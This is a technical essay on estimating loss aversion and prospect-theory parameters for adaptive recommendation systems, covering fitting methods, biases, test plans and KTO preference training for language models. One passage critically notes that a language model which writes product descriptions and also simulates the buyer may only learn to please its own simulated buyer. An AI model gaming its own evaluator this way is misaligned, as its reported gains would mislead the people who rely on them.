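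Zeif and Yechiam object to the losses used in these surveys, which were $10, $25, $50 and $100, so three of the four were smaller than the gain. They calculate that someone who answered at random would have an average λ of 3.47. The survey averages were similar, between 3.3 and 3.7. The answers were not random, since far fewer people accepted the larger losses, but the choice of losses could still have raised the estimates. The losses also appeared in increasing order, which may have led some people to accept only the smallest one, as if it were the correct answer in a test.

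### Small stakes

To remove these influences, Zeif and Yechiam ran five online experiments with about 2,000 people. They used loss amounts spread evenly around the gain and showed them in random order. The table gives the results for gambles with an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, but the λ values also draw on gambles with other losses.

| Amount won or lost | Share who took the gamble | Average λ |
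|---|---|---|
| $6, hypothetical | 50.7% | 0.92 |
| $6, real money | 68.5% | 0.64 |
| $10, hypothetical | 63.8% | Below 1 |
| $20, hypothetical | 49.8% | About 1 |
| $40, hypothetical | 34.5% | 1.16 |
| $100, hypothetical | 33.5% | 1.64 |

People showed no loss aversion for amounts up to $20. The real-money result may exaggerate their willingness to gamble, because they were risking $8 that the experimenters had just given them. The difference in λ between $40 and $100 is also less certain than it looks, because almost the same share of people took each gamble and the two experiments used different lists of losses.

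The wording also affected λ. In the $6 gambles, λ averaged 1.00 when people could accept or reject the gamble, and 0.84 when they chose between the gamble and getting nothing. An adaptive system nearly always asks users to accept or reject, which makes refusal the easy default.

Most options in such systems have small stakes. For the driver in the toll example, who values a minute at $0.80, a five-minute detour costs $4. These results support a λ near 1 for stakes this small, but they are weaker evidence about the right λ for a suggestion that could make the driver miss a flight.

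Small losses can still affect choices, as Posey, Kwasnica and Geier (2026) show in *The coexistence of loss aversion and regret aversion in decision making*. Wagner (2026) describes the experiment in *People avoid loss, regret rather than rely on 'risk-return' financial strategy*. The researchers gave 228 people $17 each and asked them to choose repeatedly between two gambles, each with a 75% chance of producing the better of its two results. In one example, participants could win or lose $7 on the first gamble. The second gamble improved every round, such as from a $1 win or $6 loss to a $2 win or $5 loss. Participants were 10 percentage points more likely to avoid the second gamble if they could still lose money on it, and they often switched to it as soon as they could not.

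A loss weight alone does not predict a jump at that exact point. With a straight-line value function, each dollar of possible loss removed makes the second gamble more attractive by the same amount. A separate penalty for any chance of losing would fit a jump better. A designer who sees this pattern among users could guarantee that the option never leaves them worse off, which may raise acceptance more than a small improvement in the average outcome.

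The experiment also tested regret by showing participants either the result of only the gamble they had chosen or the results of both gambles. Women were six percentage points more likely to avoid a gamble they might regret, while men's choices did not change. Possible losses had a larger effect than regret. An app that tells drivers how long the rejected route would have taken may therefore change which routes they accept, even if it offers the same routes.

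### The range of gains and losses

Loss aversion may also depend on the other amounts people have seen. According to the theory of decision by sampling, people judge a gain by its rank among other gains they have seen, and a loss by its rank among other losses. If gains go up to $40 and losses up to $20, a $10 loss ranks as high among the losses as a $20 gain does among the gains, so people would appear to have a λ of 2.

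Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, tested this prediction by giving different groups different ranges of gains and losses. With gains up to $40 and losses up to $20, the median λ was between 1.59 and 1.81 in three experiments. It was between 1.00 and 1.23 with equal ranges, and between 0.81 and 0.93 with gains up to $20 and losses up to $40. In a fourth experiment, gains up to $60 and losses up to $20 produced a median of 2.28. Reversing those ranges gave 1.01, although the theory predicts a value below 1.

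André and de Langhe (2021) showed in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart* that this comparison was invalid, because each group's λ came from a different set of gambles. When they used only the gambles that all groups had seen, the differences in λ disappeared.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) accept this criticism of the λ estimates in their reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*. But they point out that the groups still accepted the shared gambles at very different rates, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts. They also doubt that λ can describe a person. In another dataset, they estimated each participant's λ separately from two random halves of the choices. People with the same rank in the first half had widely scattered ranks in the second. André and de Langhe dispute this reply too, in *How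 (Not) to Test Theory With Data*.

The change in acceptance matters for an adaptive system even if nobody can say whether λ caused it. Suppose an assistant's bad suggestions used to waste up to 20 minutes and now waste at most 5. If users rank losses against others they have seen, a 5-minute mistake will seem worse than before, and they may reject suggestions they would once have accepted. A designer who compares λ before and after such a change should use options that users saw in both periods.

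Users also learn about many losses from experience rather than from descriptions. Busch and Pachur (2024), in *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?*, found no credible difference in loss aversion between the two, but few studies have tested for one with gambles that mix gains and losses.

### Loss aversion in product choice

The choices adaptive systems offer are more like choices between products than like coin tosses. One of Mrkva and colleagues' samples was 360 recent car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They stated prices for changes in safety, comfort, fuel economy and navigation, both as sellers giving up a feature and as people choosing whether to get it. Dividing the selling price by the choosing price gives a λ for each feature, and only 4% of these ratios were below 1. The same people had an average λ of just 1.12 in gambles with a €6 gain.

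Buyers who knew more about a feature had a lower λ for that feature, while their knowledge of other features mattered much less. One λ per user may therefore be too simple, since a user who understands fuel economy but knows little about navigation could need a different weight for each. But experience does not always reduce loss aversion. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026) reports that business owners and managers with more market experience were more loss averse. In a retail chain's staffing decisions, loss aversion was strong on slow days and disappeared on busy ones.

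The ratio of selling to buying prices may not measure the λ that belongs in the interruption threshold. Zeif and Yechiam asked 400 people to set buying and selling prices for a lottery ticket. The average selling price was 1.73 times the buying price, but the same people had an average λ of 0.91 in the $6 gambles. The two measures correlated at only 0.16, compared with 0.55 for a similar pair in Mrkva and colleagues' study. People may ask for more when selling because they want a good deal or don't want to trade.

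Purchase records create a different problem, which Bell and Lattin described in 2000. Price-sensitive shoppers tend to buy when prices are low, so their reference price is low and most prices look like losses to them. Less sensitive shoppers have higher reference prices and see more prices as gains. If a model assumes that everyone is equally sensitive, the strong reactions of price-sensitive shoppers make losses appear to count for more than they do.

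A small example shows how large this effect can be. A product costs $3, $4 or $5 equally often. One shopper's reference price is $3, and each extra dollar lowers the product's appeal by 2 points. Another shopper's reference price is $4, and each dollar above or below it changes the appeal by 1 point. The only gain is the second shopper's at $3, with a slope of 1 point per dollar. The losses are 1 and 2 dollars for the first shopper and 1 dollar for the second, and the best-fitting line through them has a slope of 1.83. Pooling the two shoppers would therefore give a λ of 1.83, even though neither is loss averse.

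When Bell and Lattin allowed price sensitivity to vary between buyers in supermarket records, their estimates of loss aversion fell substantially and were often no longer statistically significant. A route planner could similarly overestimate loss aversion if it assumed that every driver valued time equally. Drivers who care most about time have probably already found fast routes, so most suggestions are losses for them, and their frequent rejections would look like loss aversion.

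Neumann and Böckenholt's 2014 meta-analysis of brand choice combined 109 estimates from 33 studies. According to Brown and colleagues, its basic model gave an average λ of 1.49, and a model that accounted for differences between the studies gave 1.73. Estimates were lower in studies that allowed for differences between buyers, which fits Bell and Lattin's argument. They were also lower when the reference point was external, such as another price on the shelf, than when it was internal, such as a remembered price. A λ of 1.5 is therefore a more reasonable comparison than 2.25 for a choice between products, but these studies concern what people pay, not what they lose by reading an explanation.

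### What a rejected suggestion costs

The weight λ has no effect until the designer has identified a loss. A user who rejects an explanation or a recommendation may have lost time, attention or trust in the system, or nothing at all. Users lose almost nothing by ignoring one item in a list of twenty, but closing a window that covers their work takes a few seconds and may interrupt their train of thought.

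Researchers have measured some of these losses, mostly by studying interruptions and mistakes in general. Mark, Gudith and Klocke reported in 2008 that people who were interrupted during an office task finished it faster, with no loss of quality, but felt more stress, frustration and time pressure. A system that recorded only time would have counted these interruptions as a benefit. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when it predicted better than a person. This is evidence that errors reduce trust, but not that unwanted, harmless suggestions do.

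None of these results gives a λ for rejected suggestions, because estimating one would require measuring a gain and a loss on the same scale. The COMPASS user study didn't measure the cost of a rejection either. Attention is especially hard to interpret. *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses* notes that people pay more attention to losses than to gains even when their choices show no loss aversion, so a user who looks at a warning for a long time may not give it extra weight in the decision.

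Treating every rejection as a full loss can stop a system from making useful suggestions. Suppose users accept a suggestion 60% of the time and gain 1 unit when they do. If each rejection counts as a loss of 1 unit and λ is 2.25, the score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 2.25 = −0.3, and the system stops making the suggestion. If users lose only 0.1 units by closing the suggestion, the score with the same λ and a linear value function is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.51. In this example, the size of the loss affects the score far more than its weight does.

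A designer should also model lost trust as an outcome, because it makes the user less likely to accept good suggestions later. To estimate this effect, the designer can withhold weak suggestions from a random group of users and compare how often they and the other users accept strong suggestions in the following weeks. Raising λ to account for lost trust would penalise every loss in proportion to its size, including losses that don't affect trust.

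### Choosing a value

A sensible starting point is λ = 1, with gains and losses in the same unit. The designer can then calculate how large λ would have to be to change each decision. With a straight-line value function, a benefit b and a cost c, the system should make a suggestion as long as λ is below

p × b / ((1 − p) × c)

The table gives this break-even value for four invented suggestions.

| Suggestion | Chance that it helps | Minutes saved if it helps | Minutes lost if not | Break-even λ |
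|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a later train | 85% | 10 | 50 | 1.13 |
| Take a different road | 60% | 6 | 6 | 1.50 |
| Use a keyboard shortcut | 80% | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Rewrite a paragraph | 50% | 5 | 1 | 5.00 |

The designer could use 1 to 2.9 as a plausible range for λ, from no loss aversion to the upper end of the range for individual papers. The system should offer to rewrite the paragraph at any λ in this range, so more research on loss aversion would not change that decision. The other three decisions depend on λ, so they justify the effort of measuring it.

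The simplest way to measure λ is to ask users to make choices in the unit that the system scores. The designer could offer a choice between the usual road and a new road that is equally likely to save 6 minutes or lose 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. Someone who takes the new road when the possible loss is 4 minutes but not when it is 5 has a λ between 1.2 and 1.5, assuming that value changes linearly with minutes gained or lost and that probabilities are not weighted. Zeif and Yechiam's results suggest spreading the losses evenly around the gain, showing them in random order, and asking users to choose between two named roads instead of asking whether they would accept the new one. Repeating the questions with gains of 2 and 30 minutes would show whether λ rises with the stakes. The designer should use the answers to set a value for a group of users, because individual estimates are unstable.

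Estimating λ from acceptances and rejections avoids hypothetical questions, but the designer then has to separate loss aversion from inertia and from differences in how much users care about time or money. With any method, the designer should report the choice at several values of λ. In the toll example, a driver on the slow route can switch to one that saves $8 worth of time for an extra $6. The driver switches if λ is below 1.29 with an exponent of 0.88, or below 1.33 with a linear value function. At Walasek and colleagues' average of 1.31, the driver switches only with the linear function. At Brown and colleagues' 1.955, the driver stays on the slow route with either function.

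## Fitting the model to accept and reject data and testing it

A system that logs what it showed and how each user responded can estimate α and λ from that log instead of using values estimated elsewhere. The calculation is routine, but each acceptance or rejection gives little information about the shape of the value function, so very different parameters can fit the same log.

### The likelihood

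For an option with a certain outcome x, the probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v(x − R) − h)/T))

Here R is the reference point and T is the temperature of the choice rule. The threshold h is the value an option must exceed for the user to accept it more often than not. In prospect theory, h is the value of rejecting. In real logs, it also reflects inertia, the effort of switching and the effect of a default button, so estimating h is safer than setting it to zero. If the outcome is uncertain, the prospect's value V replaces v(x − R).

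Let y be 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The log-likelihood of the whole log is

ln L = Σᵢ [yᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)]

Fitting the model means searching for the values of α, λ, R, h and T that maximize the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to users' actual responses. If the model predicts an 80% chance that a user will accept a suggestion, an acceptance adds ln 0.8, or −0.22, to the sum, and a rejection adds ln 0.2, or −1.61. The search should start from several points because the kink at R can give the sum more than one peak.

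### Why different parameters fit the same answers

The table gives predicted acceptance rates for routes that save 5, 10 and 20 minutes, with the reference point at zero.

| Parameters | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, T = 6.1, h = 10.2 | 30% | 49% | 83% |
| α = 0.88, T = 4, h = 7.6 | 30% | 50% | 83% |
| α = 0.5, T = 0.9, h = 3.07 | 28% | 53% | 83% |

A lower exponent compresses the values, and a lower temperature makes users more sensitive to the differences that remain, so the two changes nearly cancel. If the true exponent is 0.88 and the three routes appear equally often, about 3,500 answers would be needed to favour 0.88 over 0.5 by a factor of seven, and about 39,000 to favour it over a straight line by the same factor. Adding a route that saves 60 minutes hardly helps, because all three settings predict that more than 99% of users will accept it.

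A choice between two good routes is more informative. If the screen shows two routes that save 60 and 50 minutes, the three settings predict that 84%, 80% and 68% of users will choose the faster one. A designer who wants to estimate the exponent should therefore collect some choices between two options, including some where both options are far from the reference point.

The same trade-off appears in laboratory data. *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models* (Scheibehenne and Pachur, 2014) fitted prospect theory to the choices of 64 people, who each answered 138 money-gamble problems in each of two sessions a week apart. At the group level, the correlation between the exponent and the sensitivity of choice (1/T) was −0.92. *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition* (Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne,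 2020) found strong correlations in other models that combine a value function with a probabilistic choice rule, including models of memory and categorisation. In its simulations, the correlations made it harder to detect real differences between groups.

Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues report that modeling errors differently can reduce the problem. For example, they suggest a constant error rate, which assumes that people choose the worse option a fixed share of the time. The size of the difference in value then doesn't affect the choice, so the exponent can't trade off against the noise. But this works only when options are uncertain or have several attributes. If the options are guaranteed savings in minutes, the exponent has no effect under a constant error rate.

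A change in the threshold can offset a change in the reference point. Suppose α = 1, λ = 2 and T = 5. A reference point of 10 minutes with a threshold of zero then gives the same predictions as a reference point of 5 with a threshold of 5, as long as every route saves at least 10 minutes. For a route that saves only 5 minutes, the first pair predicts an acceptance rate of 12% and the second predicts 27%. If λ and T are already known, about 30 answers to that route would be enough to favour the right pair by a factor of seven, but a system that has learned to show only good routes will not collect those answers.

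Estimating λ requires losses of different sizes. Suppose every suggestion has an even chance of saving g minutes or losing 6. With a straight-line value function and no probability weights, its value is 0.5g − 3λ, and the second term is the same for every suggestion. The model therefore predicts the same acceptance rates for a user with λ = 2 and no threshold as for a user with λ = 1 and a threshold of 3. Their predicted rates differ for a suggestion with an even chance of saving 24 minutes or losing 12. At a temperature of 5, the first user accepts it 50% of the time and the second 65%. If the log contains only losses, λ can't be estimated separately, because doubling λ, the threshold h and the temperature T together leaves every prediction unchanged.

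λ is even harder to estimate when gains and losses have separate exponents. *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, 2011) showed that the model can then produce loss aversion without the parameter λ. For example, with exponents of 0.80 for gains and 0.95 for losses, a loss of 100 counts twice as much as a gain of 100 even at λ = 1. The paper also found that estimates of λ tend to be too low when both exponents are free, which is why Scheibehenne and Pachur used a single exponent.

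Balcombe, Bardsley and colleagues argue in *Estimating Parametric Loss Aversion with Prospect Theory* that researchers should test whether the exponents are equal instead of assuming it. Using the power function, they rejected equal exponents in data from Ghanaian farmers. They propose reporting an average of the loss weight, λz^(β−α), over the sizes z that matter. With λ = 2, α = 0.88 for gains and β = 0.80 for losses, the geometric mean over one, ten and thirty minutes is 1.72. Their argument is sound, but few accept and reject logs could support the test, so a single exponent is the better default.

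### Pooling information across users

Most users give too few answers to fit the model to each of them separately, and using one set of parameters for everyone ignores real differences between users. Hierarchical estimation is a compromise that assumes each user's parameters come from a shared distribution and estimates that distribution and the individual parameters together.

Suppose the group has a mean λ of 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimate from one user's answers alone is 4 with a standard error of 1.5. If both distributions are normal, the combined estimate weights the group mean and the user's estimate by the inverse of their variances, which gives 2.0. If more answers reduce the standard error to 0.3 and the user's estimate stays at 4, the same calculation gives 3.4.

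Nilsson and colleagues simulated choices from known parameters and checked how well each method recovered those parameters. The hierarchical method was somewhat more accurate than fitting each person separately, and its estimates varied less. However, all the simulated people shared the same parameters, which favours a method that pulls individual estimates towards the group.

Scheibehenne and Pachur compared the methods using data from real people, with mixed results. Hierarchical estimates from the two sessions were closer together in absolute terms, but they did not rank people more consistently from one week to the next, and they ranked them less consistently on choice sensitivity. When the researchers used first-session estimates to predict second-session choices, the average probability that the model gave to the actual choice differed by only 0.003 between the methods. The hierarchical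 method did better on a likelihood-based measure, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

Some of the extreme individual estimates were real, since the same people had extreme values in both sessions. Pulling their estimates towards the group average removed true differences. This pull was strongest for the parameters that traded off against each other. A hierarchical model therefore relies on the group average when parameters are poorly identified, without fixing the identification problem, and a designer may mistake the resulting neat estimates for knowledge about individuals.

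A well-estimated λ may not stay accurate. *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (Pachur et al., 2018) reports an experiment in which directing people's attention to losses or to gains changed the λ that fitted their choices. A redesign that prints possible delays in red could also change λ by drawing attention to losses, so the designer should refit the model afterward.

### The system chooses which answers it gets

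Accept and reject data exist only for options that the system showed. Suppose users would accept a new kind of explanation 60% of the time. There is a 16% chance that the first two users both reject it, and COMPASS's formula would then estimate its acceptance rate at 25%. If every alternative has a higher estimate, the system stops showing the new explanation and never corrects its estimate.

Showing a route selectively also distorts the fitted parameters. Suppose 500 relaxed drivers accept a slower but cheaper route 60% of the time and 500 hurried drivers accept it 20% of the time, so the true average is 40%. The system has learned to show the route to 90% of the relaxed drivers and 10% of the hurried ones. The log then contains 450 answers from relaxed drivers, with 270 acceptances, and 50 from hurried drivers, with 10 acceptances, for an overall acceptance rate of 56%. A model fitted without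 correcting for the selection would underestimate how much drivers mind losing time.

Reweighting corrects this if the system recorded the probability of showing each option. The designer divides each answer by that probability, so an answer from a relaxed driver counts as 1/0.9 and one from a hurried driver as 1/0.1. This gives 300 + 100 acceptances among 1,000 drivers, the correct 40%. Including the type of driver in the model would also work if the log contains everything that influenced the selection. Neither method helps if hurried drivers never saw the route. Reweighting is also unstable when the probabilities are very small, because a few answers then count for hundreds.

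The system should therefore choose at random among safe options on a small share of occasions. This matters most if the model is wrong. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) examines experiments in which a program picks each question to learn as much as possible from the answer. If the program's model is wrong, picking questions this way can bias the estimates, and the bias grows with the model's error. Designers cannot be sure that prospect theory is the right model of their users, and showing random options lets them test the theory without relying on it.

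### What the model has to beat

The model should predict answers that were not used to fit it. The best measure is usually log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the user's actual choice. Lower values are better. For the three routes in the first table, a model that predicts the overall acceptance rate of 54% for every route has a log loss of 0.690. The curve with the true exponent of 0.88, the curve with an exponent of 0.5 and the straight line all have a log loss of 0.585, so almost all the improvement comes from knowing how many minutes each route saves.

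Three rivals are essential:

- Plain acceptance rates, with a separate count for each option and, where there is enough data, each group of users.
- A logistic model with a straight line for each attribute, which is the same model with α = 1 and λ = 1.
- A flexible learned model, such as boosted decision trees or a neural network, with exactly the same inputs.

The share of correct predictions is a poor substitute for these comparisons. *Using hierarchical Bayesian methods to examine the tools of decision-making* cites an estimate that prospect theory typically predicts 75% to 80% of choices between two options. If users accept 78% of suggestions, a program that always predicts acceptance is right about as often.

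A rival model without a reference point is also worth testing. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, Harrison and Swarthout (2016) gave students 100 choices between lotteries with real gains and losses. Most participants seemed to subtract losses from the money they had received for the experiment and judge the net payment. Rank-dependent utility, which weights probabilities but has no reference point, fitted better than prospect theory overall, and so did expected utility in many cases. In an app, the equivalent model would score total travel time instead of minutes gained or lost.

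The flexible model shows how much predictable behaviour prospect theory misses. In *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices between about 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks on them. Some networks had to value each gamble separately, as prospect theory does, using a learned value function and weighting function. Others could use any function of both gambles. The constraints helped when there was little data, but with plentiful data the unconstrained networks predicted better, because how people valued one gamble depended on the other. The paper's best interpretable model switched between different value and weighting functions depending on the pair of gambles.

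*Beyond analytic bounds*, by Agassi and Plonsky, describes conflicting results from later comparisons of how well prospect theory predicts choices. He, Analytis and Bhatia compared 58 published models in 2022. A version of prospect theory best predicted choices for gambles with gains and for gambles that mixed gains and losses. In two open competitions, in 2015 and 2018, the best predictions came from versions of BEAST, a model in which people combine an estimate of the average payoff with a few imagined outcomes. The 2018 winner used BEAST's predictions as inputs to a machine-learning model.

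That combination suits a product with a large log. The designer can add the prospect-theory score to the flexible model's inputs and see whether held-out predictions improve. If they don't, the other inputs already contain any useful information in the score. With only a few hundred answers, the straight-line logistic model is a better comparison for prospect theory, because a flexible model will probably overfit.

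Stott (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory functional menagerie*, found that the best formula for one part of prospect theory depends on the formulas for the others. A power value function predicted best when combined with a logistic choice rule and a one-parameter weighting function. An improvement from curving the value function may therefore disappear when the designer changes the choice rule, so the main comparison is worth repeating with a second rule.

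### What published systems have tested

Ge and colleagues built a recommender that beat four rivals on six datasets, and they also tested three ablations, versions that each lack one component. Removing the personalised value function lowered performance by 67% on average, removing the reference point lowered it by more than 46%, and replacing the probability weights with plain probabilities lowered it by about a third. These effects are large, but none of them shows that a curved value function helps.

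The version "without value function" still has a curve, but it uses one set of exponents and one loss weight for everyone, so comparing it with the full model measures the benefit of personal parameters. On Amazon's film and television products, removing those parameters lowered the top-ten ranking score from 20.7 to 6.3 out of 100, far below the 15.1 of the simplest competing model. Because the model did worse than basic methods without them, the personal parameters were probably capturing who likes what, which is a recommender's ordinary task. For the electronics data, the formula for the number of parameters gives about 4.9 million, nearly nine for each recorded interaction.

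The test of the reference point has a different flaw. With the reference at zero, the outcome becomes price × tanh(rating), and tanh is 0.995 for three stars and 0.9999 for five. This version can barely distinguish a mediocre product from an excellent one, which would hurt its predictions whether or not buyers have reference points.

Ge and colleagues also restricted the exponents to values between 0 and 1, and multiplied gains by a factor between 0 and 1. The fitted model was therefore certain to show diminishing sensitivity and extra weight on losses. Balcombe and colleagues criticise experiments on loss aversion for the same reason, since a design that allows only λ above 1 can't provide evidence of loss aversion. A version that set α = 1 and λ = 1 but kept all the personal parameters would have tested the value function directly.

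In *Human Behavioral Models Using Utility Theory and Prospect Theory*, Annaswamy and Nair (2022) modelled whether passengers would accept a shared ride with an uncertain travel time. They surveyed 955 people in the Boston area and fitted a logistic model of the choice between public transport, a shared ride and a private ride. They then estimated prospect theory's parameters from choices between an uncertain shared ride and a certain alternative.

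The median λ was 11.9 and the mean was 20.0. Because the exponents for gains and losses differ, λ alone doesn't show how much more losses count than gains. At the median parameters, and with the survey's estimate of how much a dollar matters, a $1 loss counts about 8 times as much as a $1 gain, and a $10 loss about 11 times as much as a $10 gain. Yet in the survey's money lotteries, the median ratio of gain to loss was 1.03, which implies almost no loss aversion. The fitted weighting function for losses is also nearly flat, giving a 10% chance a weight of 0.33 and a 90% chance a weight of 0.48. Respondents may have disliked shared rides for reasons the model left out, or hardly used the stated probabilities, so the high λ may not reflect loss aversion alone.

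Annaswamy and Nair state that the prospect-theory model predicts acceptance more accurately than conventional utility theory, but they don't compare the two on held-out choices. Although their survey shows that the method can produce parameters, it does not show that a ride service would predict acceptance better with them than with the logistic model it had already fitted.

*LLM-Based Product Recommendation with Prospect Theoretic Self Alignment Strategy* (Zhang, Cheng and Nouvel, 2025) uses prospect theory to train a language model that acts as a seller. The model receives a user's query and a set of products, writes descriptions suited to that user, and simulates the user's decision to judge whether each description would lead to a purchase. The training aims for descriptions with high perceived value rather than likely text. Using real product data, Zhang, Cheng and Nouvel report substantial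 improvements in recommendation quality and in how well the results match users' intent.

Several parts of this design could produce such a gain, including the rewritten descriptions and the simulated buyer. To show that the value function caused it, one would have to train a second version with the same data and simulated buyer but with α = 1 and λ = 1. Sales to real customers would be a stronger test, because a model that both writes the descriptions and simulates the buyer may only learn to write descriptions that its own simulated buyer accepts.

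The evidence for the curve is no clearer in other systems. ArcRec performed well with a linear price term, Xu and Zhang's value function outperformed a neural network only when combined with probability weights, and the COMPASS study did not compare r^0.88 with plain r.

### Simulated users

Some designers use language models as stand-ins for users because they can easily collect thousands of acceptances and rejections this way. Parameters fitted to these answers describe the language model, and would need to be tested against human choices to find out whether they also describe people.

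*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) fitted the same choice model to LLMs and people, with hierarchical estimates for each group, as they chose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. LLMs that reasoned before answering explored about as much as people when the payoffs were stable, but adapted less well when the payoffs changed. This difference matters here because the options in an adaptive system change all the time. *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs* (2025) tested gambles more directly and concluded that prospect theory does not reliably describe LLMs' choices, especially when words such as "probably" replace numbers.

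Training a language model on human choices can make it behave more like people. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models in nearly every case. Such a model could serve as the flexible rival, but real users are still needed because almost none of those experiments involved accepting a suggestion from software.

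A designer can check a simulator by giving it and a few hundred real users the same options, then comparing acceptance rates option by option. Similar fitted values of α and λ don't show that the simulator behaves like the users, because very different acceptance behaviour can produce them when the threshold and temperature are also fitted. Until a simulator passes this check, it is mainly useful for testing the fitting code.

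### Failure signs and a test plan

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| α or λ ends at the limit of its allowed range | The answers do not determine it | Fix it at 1 |
| λ changes greatly with small changes in h or T | Losses are too similar in size | Show losses of several sizes |
| λ is far above 3 | λ has absorbed a dislike that the score leaves out | Add the missing attribute or a fixed penalty |
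| Two random halves of a user's answers give different parameters | Too few answers per user | Use group values |
| Predictions are good for logged options and poor for randomly shown ones | Feedback bias | Reweight the log and show more options at random |
| The flexible model is far ahead | Wrong reference point, missing interactions or the wrong curve | Find the options where the predictions differ most |
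| The parameters shift after a change of layout | Attention or difficulty | Refit after the change |

Errors in code can also produce plausible parameters. In *Correction*, Blake, Cannon and Wright (2025) revised an estimate from a representative survey of about 4,000 people in the United Kingdom. They had reported that a loss of £500 counted 2.41 times as much as an equal gain, but after they fixed a coding error, the figure was 1.80. The wrong figure didn't look suspicious because it was close to the well-known estimate of 2.25. The plan below therefore begins with artificial data.

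1. Generate artificial answers from known parameters, using the options that the system will really show, and fit the model to them. If the fit does not recover the parameters, change the options or fix some of the parameters before collecting real data.
2. Log every option shown, its probability of being shown, the alternatives on the screen and the user's response. Choose at random on a small share of occasions.
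3. Set aside a test set of randomly shown options. If the system has to serve new people, keep all of some users' answers out of the fitting. If conditions change over time, hold out the latest weeks.
4. Fit the plain acceptance rates and the straight-line model with α = 1 and λ = 1. Then free λ alone, α alone and both together, keeping the same inputs, threshold, temperature and personal parameters throughout. Fit the flexible model last.
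5. Compare log loss on the test set, and resample whole users to see how uncertain the differences are. Keep the straight line unless freeing a parameter gives an improvement that holds up under resampling.
6. Count how often the fitted curve would choose a different option from the straight line. If it does so often enough to matter, assign users at random to the two scores and compare what happens to them after they accept, as well as how often they accept.

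## Training language models on approved and disapproved outputs

If a language model writes the options, a log of acceptances and rejections can train it to write better ones, as well as help a system choose among existing ones. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO*, trains a model on single outputs marked desirable or undesirable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method from 2023, needs two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. Such pairs are scarce and expensive to collect, while many products already have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

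### The loss, step by step

KTO uses two copies of a language model. The reference model, π_ref, stays fixed. It has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training changes the other copy, π. For a prompt x and an answer y, the implied reward is

r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. It is measured in nats, and each extra nat means the answer's probability is about 2.7 times higher.

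The reward needs a baseline, z₀. In theory this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is the average reward of the answers the trained model would write. Sampling those answers is slow, so KTO takes a small batch of examples and pairs each prompt with the next prompt's answer. It averages the rewards of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. If three mismatched pairs have rewards of 3, −1 and 4, then z₀ = 2. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't use the matching answers because people often picked those for being especially good or bad, which gives them unusually large rewards. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased.

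The value of an output depends on its label:

v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable output

v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable output

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the same logistic curve as in the choice rule. β sets how quickly the curve flattens, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on the two labels. The loss for each output is its weight minus its value, and training lowers the average loss.

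Suppose β = 0.1, both weights are 1, and z₀ = 2. A user approved an answer whose log-probability has risen from −60 under the reference model to −50. Its reward is 10, its value is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and its loss is 0.31. A user disapproved of another answer, whose log-probability has risen from −40 to −35. Its reward is 5, its value is σ(−0.3) = 0.43, and its loss is 0.57. Training will make the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If the second answer's log-probability falls to −46, its reward is −6 and its loss drops to 0.31.

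The strength of each push on an answer's log-probability is

λ × β × σ(β(r − z₀)) × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

The push is largest at the baseline, where it is 0.025 with these settings. The approved answer gets a push of 0.021, and the disapproved answer gets 0.024 before its probability falls. An approved answer 50 nats below the baseline gets only 0.0007.

The baseline matters because a model can raise the probability of an approved answer crudely, for example by making the same kind of text more likely after any prompt. This also makes the mismatched pairs more likely, which raises the baseline z₀. If the reward of the approved answer rises from 10 to 14 while z₀ rises from 2 to 6, the loss stays at 0.31. To lower the loss, the model has to learn what makes the answer suit its prompt.

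Not all later papers define the baseline this way. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) describes KTO's baseline as the average reward of approved answers to their own prompts. The average reward of the approved answers in a batch then equals the baseline, however much the model has improved on them. A designer who uses a library's version of KTO should check which baseline the code computes.

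### What KTO keeps from prospect theory

KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and S-shaped curve, which flattens in both directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with a logistic curve because the power function's exponent made training numerically unstable. The logistic curve flattens much faster. With α = 0.88, the power function adds 73% as much value between 40 and 50 units above the reference point as between 0 and 10. With β = 0.1, the logistic curve adds only 5% as much. The 1992 experiments with money gambles found no sign of such strong flattening.

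KTO also sets its weights by label, so an approved answer keeps the weight λ_D even when its reward is below the baseline, where prospect theory would apply λ. The two weightings match only if training ends with all approved answers above the baseline and all disapproved ones below it. KTO also leaves out the probability weighting function.

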